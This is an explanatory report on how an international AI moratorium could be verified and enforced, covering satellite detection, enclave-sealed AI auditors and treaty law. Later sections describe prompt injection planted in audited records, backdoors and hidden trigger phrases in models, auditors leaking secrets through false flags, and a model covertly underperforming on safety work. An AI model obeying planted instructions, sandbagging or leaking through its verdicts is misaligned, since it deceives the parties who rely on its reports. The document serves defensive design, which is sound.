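Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes how AI could use existing information to help verify compliance. Members of the convention exchange voluntary annual reports, which software could compare across languages and check for omissions. It could also search public records for warning signs, such as a sudden change in a laboratory's purchases or a sharp fall in its publications. Human analysts would treat the results as leads rather than findings of guilt. The article suggests a one-year voluntary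 trial.

The main technical problem is uneven data. Of the 113 countries that submitted reports, 74 kept theirs restricted. A model that used only public data could flag the most open countries more often because it had more information about them. An AI moratorium would face the same problem if one country published its building permits and power data and its rival did not.

Some experts saw the speech as a political opportunity. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged the convention's members to use it and spend less time on the proposal's details. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which published the commentary, reported that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

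There has been little visible progress since. After the convention's meetings in December 2025, The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed* noted that neither the White House nor the State Department had released a document explaining the plan. A working group on strengthening the convention failed to adopt a final report that month, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The group's second-to-last session, in August 2026, also produced only a procedural report, and officials were still circulating new drafts of the main report a week later, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's deadline is December 2026.

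The convention's members have disagreed about verification for decades, and software cannot settle that disagreement. According to the Georgetown article, AI can help members interpret the information they share, but it cannot create inspection powers they have not agreed to.

### Deceiving the model

Nobody has a collection of images of secret AI data centres to train a detector on. Parada and colleagues describe a similar shortage for nuclear sites, where there are few historical examples, many images are sensitive, and labelling them takes expert time. A detector trained on ordinary data centres may not recognise one disguised as a factory. To measure this weakness, a monitoring body could ask a cooperative government to disguise some test sites and see how many the detector finds.

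A violator could also target the detector. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article on threats to AI analysis of satellite images, cites research on physical patterns that prevent detectors from recognising objects and on backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model.

Decoys work by creating extra false alarms. In the earlier example, 90 decoys that passed both checks would lower the chance that a flag is correct from 26% to 3.5%. Building that many would be expensive and might attract attention. But a violator could get some of the same effect by choosing a site among many similar buildings.

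Parada and colleagues warn that governments could use AI to forge satellite images, to hide their own sites or incriminate a rival. Governments altered images long before AI. A Swedish agency, for example, once edited aerial photographs to show trees and fields in place of a government headquarters. Monitors can reduce the risk by buying images of the same place from several companies and comparing them.

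Keeping the classifier's design secret makes evasion harder. When Rahman and Tajdari let the simulated evaders study the classifier's inner workings, some of the disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After further training on similar attacks, the classifier detected 43% to 87% of the attacks it had not trained on.

### Owning the model and acting on its alarms

Governments are unlikely to accept an accusation based on a model they cannot examine, especially if a rival built it. Giving every party access to a shared model would reassure them but also help violators evade detection.

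A better arrangement is for each government to run its own secret detector on images that everyone can buy. A government would then have to persuade the others with evidence about the building itself, since they would have no reason to trust its model's score. Morić and Korda note that commercial images also let a government publish evidence without revealing what its spy satellites can do.

An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to follow it up. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review include challenge inspections, but no country has ever requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. False alarms would add to this reluctance. In the earlier example, inspectors who visited all 14 flagged buildings would find nothing at about ten of them, and each wasted visit would make the next request harder to justify.

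Governments could begin by asking for an explanation. Morić and Korda argue that a refusal to cooperate or clarify is a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find. The Georgetown article proposes giving the accused government the reasons for an alarm and time to reply in writing, followed by formal consultations if doubts remain. An AI moratorium would need very short deadlines for each step, because a thousand hidden H100s could finish a training run at MIRI's limit in 29 days.

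## AI auditors that rivals could both trust

A satellite image or a power reading can raise suspicion of a violation, but inspectors often need confidential material to confirm it or rule it out. They may have to read training code to check whether a licensed run uses an approved method, or a laboratory's internal records to check whether its staff are doing banned research. Anyone who reads enough to judge compliance also learns secrets and cannot be made to forget them.

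The inspecting side has secrets too. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, itself contains dangerous knowledge. Harack (2026) adds in *AI Verification* that an operator who sees the test beforehand can prepare a model to pass it.

An AI auditor examines confidential material and reports only whether the material complies with a rule, which might protect both sides. Baker and colleagues compare it with fixed software tests and human auditors. Fixed software tests retain nothing but check only what their programmers anticipated. Human auditors can follow up a surprising result, but they remember what they read, so a cautious government might want to keep them physically isolated. An AI auditor could also follow up surprising results, and its operators could then erase its memory.

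### Sealing a model in with the records

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic idea. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely. The regulator and the company agree on a model and the exact wording of its instructions. The model reads the company's code and database, and can answer only "YES" or "NO".

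Two governments could apply the same idea to a moratorium:

1. They choose a model that both can download and test, and agree on the question, the records it may read and the permitted answers.
2. They load the model into protected hardware, which gives both sides proof that it is running the agreed software.
3. The operator sends in encrypted records that only this hardware can decrypt.
4. The model examines the records, and a separate, very simple program blocks any output that is not on the list of permitted answers.
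5. Both sides receive a signed verdict, and the hardware erases everything else.

The protected hardware is usually a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner and other software cannot read. Confidential computing relies on these enclaves. When a program starts in one, the hardware hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can then check the signature to confirm which program ran.

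Cryptography alone could also hide the records, without anyone having to trust a chip, but it is far too slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that needs about five minutes per token with a seven-billion-parameter model. Running a model in an enclave adds less than 7% to the normal time.

The signature establishes which model ran, but not whether the model judged correctly. Harack prefers code to human inspectors because people can examine every byte of the code and prove that it does its job. That is true of the program that filters the answers but not of the model, since nobody can read a model's intentions from its weights.

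### What working versions have shown

In 2026, developers released open-source software that runs an open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can download) inside an enclave. Both parties sign a plan that lists every processing step, instruction to the model and permitted output. The developers worked out two applications.

The first lets an AI company monitor its customers' conversations only for an agreed kind of misuse. The company encrypts the stored conversations, and only the enclave holds the key. The enclave rejects any question outside the agreed scope. In the second, a recurring audit, a human auditor with broad access to a laboratory works out which questions matter, then sets up an automated check that might report a single bit each week. The auditor returns periodically to confirm that the check is still connected to the laboratory's real systems.

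A recurring audit by humans is the more useful model for a moratorium. An automated check can confirm that the records it receives are in order, but an operator can withhold the records of a banned project. The human auditor looks for work that was never submitted to the check. At a declared data centre, hashes from network taps could help detect such omissions by allowing the records to be checked against the traffic that left the building.

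The developers ran example plans from start to finish on real protected hardware. In one, a company could learn only what share of a user's conversations concerned work. But any visitor to the demonstration could sign in as both parties and see both sides' data, and no determined opponent had tried to break the system's security. The prototype shows that the parts work together, but not that they would protect secrets from a government.

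*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) measures how well such an auditor judges. Rowstron built an auditor that can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and gave it the code behind 21 computer science papers. A second AI system, which could not see the code, broke each broad question into many small ones. Asked whether the code implemented its paper, the two systems together answered yes for 18 of the 21, "partial" for two and no for one, and Rowstron considers the three exceptions correct. When Rowstron swapped in a wrong paper, they answered no all 21 times. They also detected that the code for Rowstron's own project lacked the question limits described in an early draft of the paper.

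The system did worse on matters of opinion. Three of the questions concerned only the code, such as whether it seemed complete and tested. The code was identical in both rounds, yet 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed. The system also rated one project as complete when its source files were empty skeletons, according to a coding tool with full access. Questions put to an AI auditor under a treaty should therefore be about specific facts. "Does this run use a method that is not on the list?" is a much better question than "Does this research advance general-purpose AI?" However, the research ban in the MIRI draft depends on questions of the second kind.

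Rowstron only simulated the enclave and used a closed model running on Google's servers, so the records would have left the building. Duddu and He used real protected hardware and smaller open-weight models, with seven to nine billion parameters. Without defences, the models revealed confidential details in response to 49% to 100% of hostile queries. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such queries and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite it where needed. These defences reduced leaks to 4% or less.

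Even a 4% leak rate is too high for state secrets, because 17 hostile queries would have an even chance of extracting something if each independently had a 4% chance of success. The true rate may be higher, since the tests counted only the names, places, dates and similar details that a program had marked as sensitive. However, the tested models answered in free text, and an auditor limited to a few fixed words could leak far less.

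Enclaves can also protect tests of a model's behaviour. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that runs safety benchmarks inside an enclave, so that the developer can keep its model private and the auditor its test questions. Harack describes a similar demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which they inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation.

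### Whose hardware holds the secrets

Companies designed confidential computing to protect commercial data. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it. Scher and Thiergart similarly think that secure evaluation is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but that existing hardware may not be secure enough for a treaty.

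The operator has the machine in its own building and can measure its timing, power use and radio emissions for clues about what the enclave is doing. Duddu and He assume that other defences deal with such attacks and did not test them. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the enclaves on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips do not keep data in the chip's memory confidential or guarantee its erasure, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off between audits. The signing keys for Intel and Nvidia hardware come from American companies, so China would have to believe that the US government could not obtain them.

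Cankaya's sealed room avoids this problem because each side brings its own computers. Besides repeating calculations, those computers could run a language model over a sample of the records to check, for instance, whether supposed customer prompts were really training data. Harack suggests a neutral data centre for the most sensitive secrets. Either arrangement suits rival governments better than an enclave, but enclaves are available now and could serve for less sensitive records while engineers build something stronger.

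### What a verdict can give away

A verdict carries information, and a hostile questioner can choose questions to extract it. "Is the first digit of the key a 1?" is a yes-or-no question, and so is the same question about every later digit. Rowstron limits the damage by capping the number of questions. With 40 questions and four possible answers, a session can reveal at most

40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits.

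A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so stealing it this way would take 100 billion sessions. A 256-bit encryption key would take only seven sessions of yes-or-no questions, or four if the auditor could be tricked into using all four answers as a code. The cap therefore has to cover the whole life of the agreement, not just one session, and under a permanent ban any fixed allowance would eventually run out. Many valuable secrets are also very short. For example, whether a laboratory uses a particular training method is a single bit. Rowstron suggests letting the operator approve each question before the auditor answers it.

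A dishonest auditor could leak information through false accusations. Suppose its makers secretly trained it to report a violation whenever it saw a certain technique. The operator would appeal and win, but the makers would already have learned that the operator used the technique. The auditor's flag rate limits how much it can leak. An auditor that checks 7,500 records a year and flags one in a thousand can convey at most about 86 bits a year through its choice of which to flag. To send more, it would have to flag more records, which the operator would notice.

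The time an answer takes can also reveal something about the records. Duddu and He's system pads every response to a fixed length, and Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes. The enclave cannot stop a rival from combining verdicts with satellite images, power data and job advertisements. Daley points to recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has done this for a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

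### Fooling the auditor

An operator can plant instructions in the records, such as a code comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. The auditor cannot avoid such text because it has to read the files. Rowstron relies on deterrence. The operator must submit a hash of every file before the audit begins, and both sides sign a running record of everything the auditor reads, so a planted instruction may work but leaves signed evidence. The verifier can also ask the auditor whether the files contain any attempt to manipulate it.

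That evidence stays encrypted under the operator's key, so someone has to suspect a violation and have the power to make the operator decrypt it. A court can order a company to do that, but a government that had hidden a training run would refuse.

With an open-weight model, the operator can also run an identical copy in private, try thousands of planted instructions on it, and submit the one that works every time. Shumailov and colleagues give this as a reason why an open model may not be the best choice, although using an enclave requires one in practice, because outsiders cannot fully check software whose contents are secret.

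A closed model would be much harder to practice evading, but the other side would have little reason to accept it. Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing sees an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Dong wants rivals to design the verification jointly.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because the verifier and the operator need different things from the auditor. The verifier relies on the verdict, so it must trust the model to be honest. The operator mainly needs to know that the model cannot leak much, and the limits on the model's output ensure this no matter who trained it. The operator could still be falsely accused. One remedy is a panel of five closed models from five countries that issues a verdict only by majority, so three of the countries would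 have to collude to rig it. But governments might argue as hard over the choice of countries as they do over the choice of inspectors.

Both sides can test an open model and confirm that the same one is running, but a hidden response to a rare trigger phrase could survive years of testing. The better compromise is probably a pool of open models from different countries, with a jointly generated random number used to choose which one checks each record. If the pool has five models, an attack that works on only one of them would succeed about a fifth of the time. Each side could also add its own secret filter for planted instructions, so that a violator could never test an attack on the complete system. The filters would need output limits as strict as the auditor's.

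### Errors and appeals

An auditor can also fail without anybody attacking it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Neither finding concerns treaty auditors, but both are reasons not to assume that a capable model will inspect faithfully just because it has been instructed to.

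The parties could measure the auditor's reliability by mixing known violations into the records. If it caught 100 out of 100 planted cases, the parties could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of cases like those. Dong warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. This applies to the auditor as much as to the models it examines, so the planted cases would have to look like ordinary records.

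The open-source prototype's developers propose handling false alarms through an appeal inside the enclave. An operator can correct an error in the record and have the auditor look again, or propose a second question to clear up the misunderstanding. The answer could show, for example, that a suspicious name belongs to one of the operator's own products. A public log lists every failed appeal, so others can see if an operator keeps trying small changes until one works.

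A wrongly accused party often has evidence that would clear it when the accusation concerns something in the records. But an operator accused of running a second, hidden project cannot upload proof that the project does not exist, so the developers' reasoning that a wrongly accused party always has such evidence fails in that case.

Some cases will therefore reach people, and how many depends on the error rate. With 7,500 checks a year, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would lead to seven or eight disputes, which a small panel of isolated experts could settle. At 5% there would be 375, and the panel would be reading the site's secrets every day, which the auditor was supposed to prevent.

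### Whether a moratorium would allow the auditor

The image classifiers and chip-reading software used to search for violations are narrow AI, but an auditor that reads code, follows up clues and interprets a laboratory's internal messages is a general-purpose model given a narrow task. Anyone who removed it from the enclave could use it for other work, including AI research. A moratorium on general-purpose AI has to exempt such models, freeze them at today's level or do without them.

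The MIRI agreement, proposed by Scher and colleagues, would ban large new training runs but keep existing models in use, which would in effect freeze the larger auditors. The existing models include the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and the American gpt-oss-120B. Both are open-weight, so the parties could begin by requiring the two to agree on each verdict. Smaller auditors could still be replaced. Training a model with eight billion parameters on eight trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and the agreement would allow this with approval and monitoring. Adjusting an existing model to resist manipulation takes far less compute.

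A frozen auditor would probably remain reliable through a halt of five or ten years. The permitted AI systems it inspects would be frozen too, and the parties could supply documentation for new software along with the records. Under a permanent ban, violators would have decades to study the same auditor models, and the parties could respond only with new filters and small adjustments. A hidden project that succeeded might also produce a model better at deception than the auditors are at detecting it.

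An exemption would let auditors improve, but it would also create an official programme for building more capable general-purpose models, which would be excellent cover for a government that wanted to cheat. The other designs have less need for an exemption. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal would license much larger training runs, which leaves room for new auditors. Under Plan A's rising ceiling, auditors could improve along with the systems they inspect until the pause. Plan A also relies more on auditors, because their audits are meant to help expose covert projects.

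AI Frontiers argues that fixed tests, narrow classifiers and people are enough to start without AI auditors. In what it calls Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Governments could begin without waiting for new technology, and the inspectors would notice things that no one had thought to put in an AI auditor's instructions.

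If human inspectors read the other side's training records, each side would learn how the other builds its best models. Companies would object on commercial grounds, but the greater danger under a halt is that each government would be better prepared to cheat, or to resume development if the agreement collapsed. AI auditors are therefore most valuable for the small set of records that describe how to train stronger models, and human inspectors could handle most of the rest.

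## What international law can enforce and what a permanent ban would need

When an auditor or inspector reports a violation, governments have to decide what to do about it. Inside a country, a court can order a violator to stop and the police can enforce the order. No authority has that general power over countries. International law works mainly through promises that states choose to make, and a moratorium would be one of them.

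### How a treaty binds a state

A state joins a treaty by consenting to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it once the government has the approval its constitution requires. In the United States, that is a two-thirds vote of the Senate. A state that declines to join owes nothing under the treaty. *Germline genome editing*, an article on whether to halt the editing of heritable human genes, traces this rule to the equality of states in the United Nations Charter. It adds that a treaty's rules do not automatically become domestic law in a country that joins.

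A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision for that state alone. The United States joined the Genocide Convention on condition that nobody could take it to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) under the convention without its specific consent. When Yugoslavia sued over the NATO bombing of 1999, the court dismissed the case against the United States because of that reservation. A moratorium could forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

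The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the rules for leaving a treaty, which Finke (2026) outlines in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A state may withdraw on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally can't withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A permanent ban could therefore omit an exit clause, as the UN Charter does.

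Even then, a state could appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining duties. Finke thinks a likely trigger would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

Leaving the exit clause out of a treaty keeps a state legally bound but does not make it comply. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed. North Korea is therefore still formally a party, but this has done little for the civil rights of its people.

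### What the law allows after a breach

Under the rules of state responsibility, a state that breaks an international obligation must stop and repair the harm. If it refuses, an injured state may take countermeasures by suspending some of its own obligations towards the violator. It could, for example, freeze the violator's assets or suspend a trade agreement. Countermeasures must be proportionate and temporary, and may not involve force. After a serious breach of a treaty, the other parties may also suspend or end it.

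These remedies suit trade agreements, where each side can withhold a benefit the other wants, but they fit a moratorium badly. If China resumed training and the United States did the same in response, they would restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop. Governments would instead have to retaliate in another field, such as trade or finance.

Courts offer limited help in enforcing a moratorium, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom accepts it in general. The United States also did until Nicaragua sued it in 1984 for mining Nicaraguan harbours and supporting armed rebels. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost, and stopped taking part in the case.

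In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation. Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council, where the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped the claim in 1991, after a change of government, and the United States never paid or faced any other penalty.

### The Security Council and North Korea

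Only the Security Council can impose duties on countries without their individual consent. A binding decision needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. In 2001, the Council required every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* proposes using a later resolution, 1540, as a legal basis for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which would avoid negotiating a new treaty.

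A UN Security Council resolution on AI chips could bind countries that would never join a moratorium. But any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the resolution, and each could also veto action against itself. Most plans for a moratorium depend on American and Chinese agreement, which would not be enough to pass the resolution if Russia objected.

North Korea is an example of what the Security Council can achieve against a weaker state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it judges that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003, it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice to leave. According to Finke, many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

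North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. By 2017, North Korea had carried out six tests. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

Other states had almost four years to respond between North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test. A state that left an AI moratorium with 100,000 H100s still running could exceed MIRI's proposed training limit in seven hours.

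### What the UN's AI bodies can do

The UN has two new bodies for AI, and neither has the Security Council's powers. A General Assembly resolution of 26 August 2025 established a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The panel assesses evidence, and the dialogue brings governments together to discuss it. Neither body can inspect a data centre, order a company to stop training a model or punish a state.

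*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, and that the panel presented its first report. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped get both bodies created, expects the next chance to strengthen them in 2027 or 2028. Even then, they might only begin work on norms and principles. Any country can propose another General Assembly resolution sooner, but it would only be a recommendation. Oweke calls winning American support for a larger UN role "an extremely uphill task".

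Other international instruments do not fill the gap. The Council of Europe's AI convention binds the states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights and sets no limit on training. The OECD's AI principles have 47 adherents and no legal force, and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers is voluntary. These texts can still influence law indirectly. The EU's AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the reports a company publishes under the G7 code give courts a record of how careful it was.

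### How the Montreal Protocol succeeded

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that a worldwide ban can work. It has phased out about 98% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its 198 parties include every member of the UN.

Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade the chemicals it controls with countries outside the agreement. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, so joining became the cheaper choice. Poorer countries received extra time to comply, and a fund pays their added costs of switching to substitutes.

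A member that falls behind can report itself to a committee and agree on a recovery plan. In 1995, Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals. The other members restricted its exports, foreign donors helped pay to close its factories, and production stopped in 2000.

Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers if two-thirds vote to do so, and the decision binds even those who vote against it. They have always agreed without a vote, but the rule gives a reluctant country a reason to compromise. A moratorium that must lower its compute threshold every year or two would need a similar rule.

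Under the MIRI draft's version of the trade measure, only members could own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This would give most countries a strong incentive to join, because so few companies make such chips. The incentive would be weaker for China, which has its own chip industry.

The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that an AI ban would lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a leading AI company has no obvious substitute for a better model. Cheating also left traces in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. A hidden training run emits nothing that can be measured as reliably from a distance.

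### Which treaties achieve their aims

Most treaties have a poorer record. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise a review that they and their colleagues published in 2022. The team screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. About 82 of these gave enough detail to be combined statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' interview with Poirier, *Do International Treaties Work?*

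Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. In those fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice associated with better results. These mechanisms allow a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

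This finding appears to count against an agreement built around verification, but it has three limitations. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the American-Soviet missile treaties, which had the most intensive inspections. "Oversight" is also a broad category, and a committee that reads governments' human rights reports has little in common with inspectors at a missile factory's gate. Finally, countries choose which treaties to join, so an association between a design feature and a result does not prove that the feature caused it.

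Monitoring probably does little if violations have no consequences. Penalties also depend on monitoring, because nobody can punish an undetected violation.

Treaties negotiated by fewer countries had larger effects, which favours starting a moratorium with the United States and China. The effects were largest around the time of signing. Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that ratification had much smaller effects and entry into force had none. If an AI agreement followed that pattern, much of its influence would come from the attention surrounding the negotiations. A five-year halt might benefit from that attention throughout, but a permanent ban would have to last long after the attention faded.

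### Penalties or help

Scholars disagree about why states obey treaties. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a "managerial school" that considers formal penalties almost irrelevant. This school holds that states rarely break treaties on purpose and more often misread an unclear rule or lack the means to follow it, so the remedy is clearer rules and practical help.

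The opposing school replies that compliance looks good because most treaties require little beyond what states would have done anyway. The more a treaty requires a state to change its behaviour, the more the state gains by cheating, and the more the treaty needs penalties.

The generally good record of compliance with international law offers little reassurance about a ban on advanced AI, because the ban would require an enormous change. Help would still be the right response to many breaches. A poor country with an incomplete chip register probably needs trained staff, and an operator with a faulty network tap needs a new one. But such help would not stop a government that had decided to build superintelligence in secret. Zaelke and Higdon (2021) argue in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law* that combining help with enforcement improves compliance more than either does alone, and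 Russia's experience under the Montreal Protocol fits that view.

### Comparing present law with a permanent ban

A permanent ban would have to go further than any one existing agreement. The table compares the ban's main requirements with today's law and with the MIRI draft.

| Requirement | Present law | Closest precedent | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal membership | States may refuse to join | Montreal Protocol | Only members may own chips that could lead to superintelligence |
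| No easy exit | Most treaties allow withdrawal after notice | UN Charter, which has no exit clause | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips |
| Compulsory access | Inspectors need the state's consent, usually given in a treaty | Challenge inspections for chemical weapons | Access within 24 hours, if the US and China both approve |
| Fast decisions | Amendments normally bind only states that accept them | Montreal's two-thirds vote | Immediate changes to limits, valid for 30 days |
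| Authority over non-members | None without a Security Council decision | Resolutions on terrorist financing | Members claim a right to act in self-defence |
| A lawful way to relax or end the ban | The treaty's own terms, or the consent of all parties | Arms treaties with fixed terms | The US and China can amend the agreement |

**Membership.** Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to attract nearly every other country. Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel did not. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, is a different problem because most governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency,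 which Scher and colleagues propose copying.

The draft would let a state leave for the same "extraordinary events" as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the state would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before the 12 months were over. Its drafters acknowledge that this goes beyond the precedents they found. Such a rule would have prevented North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the technology it had acquired as a member. If the United States left, it would have to give up most of its AI industry under Chinese supervision, and nobody could force an American president to comply.

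Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, which is shorter than about 72% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. Longer notice would better protect the countries that stay, but short notice lets a member leave quickly if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond before losing their lead.

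Under the draft, the Executive Council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. The draft compensates by stationing permanent inspectors at declared sites and giving both countries all the data that the technical body collects. But challenge inspections matter most at hidden sites, which would have no permanent inspectors.

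*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a council of 15 countries approve an inspection by majority vote. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's stronger rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. A moratorium could adopt that rule, though the United States and China would find it much harder to accept.

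Under the MIRI draft, an accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Inspectors could enter a suspected site 24 hours after the Council calls for an inspection. If the accuser waited for the explanation and the Council then decided at once, inspectors could enter about six days after the concern was raised. That would be soon enough to stop a training run on 1,000 hidden H100s, which would need 29 days to reach the training limit, but 5,000 would reach it before inspectors could enter.

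A treaty creates no duties for a country that has not accepted it. To get round this, the draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. A government that doubted the threat would regard an attack on its data centres as aggression.

**Relaxing the ban.** Finke examined the exit provisions of earlier weapons and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found that none had criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration. Its drafters suggest conditions for lifting the halt, but the articles leave the decision to the Executive Council.

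The American and Chinese governments could therefore end the ban together at any time, even if every other member objected. In the book's version, by contrast, any one member can block an amendment, which would make the ban hard to abolish but also make the articles hard to improve as AI changed.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement instead, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. If the parties could not agree on the conditions for resuming, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This is much closer to existing practice. But a known end date would give companies a reason to prepare for a burst of development, so the limits might have to cover those preparations too.

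Most parts of a permanent ban have some precedent, but no agreement applies them together to the most powerful states. Rules on withdrawal and inspection that would work against the United States or China are the hardest to establish. A temporary halt depends less on these rules because its parties give up less and know the restrictions will end.

### When power shifts

A treaty that suits both sides at signing may not suit them ten years later. Friedman makes this objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Monitoring can help determine whether a state has broken a rule, but it gives the state no reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change.

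Friedman also argues that the United States and China may struggle to agree on terms. The United States may refuse Plan A because it would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. China would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment. Better sensors would not help if every division of the benefits were unacceptable to one side or the other.

According to Friedman, Plan A's designers estimate a 48% chance that their agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.3% a year, and the chance of the agreement surviving intact would fall to 14% after 30 years and 4% after 50. These figures describe Plan A rather than a ban, and a treaty that survived its first decade might become more stable. But even a modest annual risk is a serious problem for an agreement meant to be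 permanent.

The planners reply that a government should lose more by leaving than by staying. They would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them if the deal broke down. A government that quit would risk losing the computing power it wanted to use. Friedman answers that this arrangement could tempt either side to strike first during a false alarm, and that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own.

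Monitoring also helps more than the objection implies. One common reason for leaving an arms agreement is fear that the other side is secretly pulling ahead, and good monitoring can remove that fear. It doesn't help when a government decides it would gain more by racing. Plan A's best protection against that is its planned end, because a government that dislikes the terms may tolerate them for ten years, whereas a permanent ban gives it no end date to wait for. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, and treat something like Plan A as a distant goal.

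### Who calls it a violation

Evidence of cheating is often ambiguous, as a failed hash is, so someone has to be willing to call it a violation. Officials may prefer an innocent explanation because an accusation would oblige them to act and might destroy an agreement they had spent years defending. Plan A's list of ways it could fail includes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee and leaders who underestimate risks because they want to succeed.

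Two honest governments can also disagree about the same evidence. Suppose a government compares the harm of a false accusation with the harm of ignoring a real violation. It should act when

probability of a violation > harm of a false accusation ÷ (harm of a false accusation + harm of ignoring a violation).

If ignoring a violation would be nine times as harmful as making a false accusation, a government should act when the probability of a violation is above 10%. If a false accusation would be three times as harmful as ignoring a violation, it should wait until the probability reaches 75%. Evidence that suggests a 40% chance of cheating would lead the government to act in the first case but not in the second.

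The INF Treaty had no neutral body to settle disputes over compliance. Russia denied the American accusations, and the treaty effectively ended when the United States left. The two countries still accuse each other of violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

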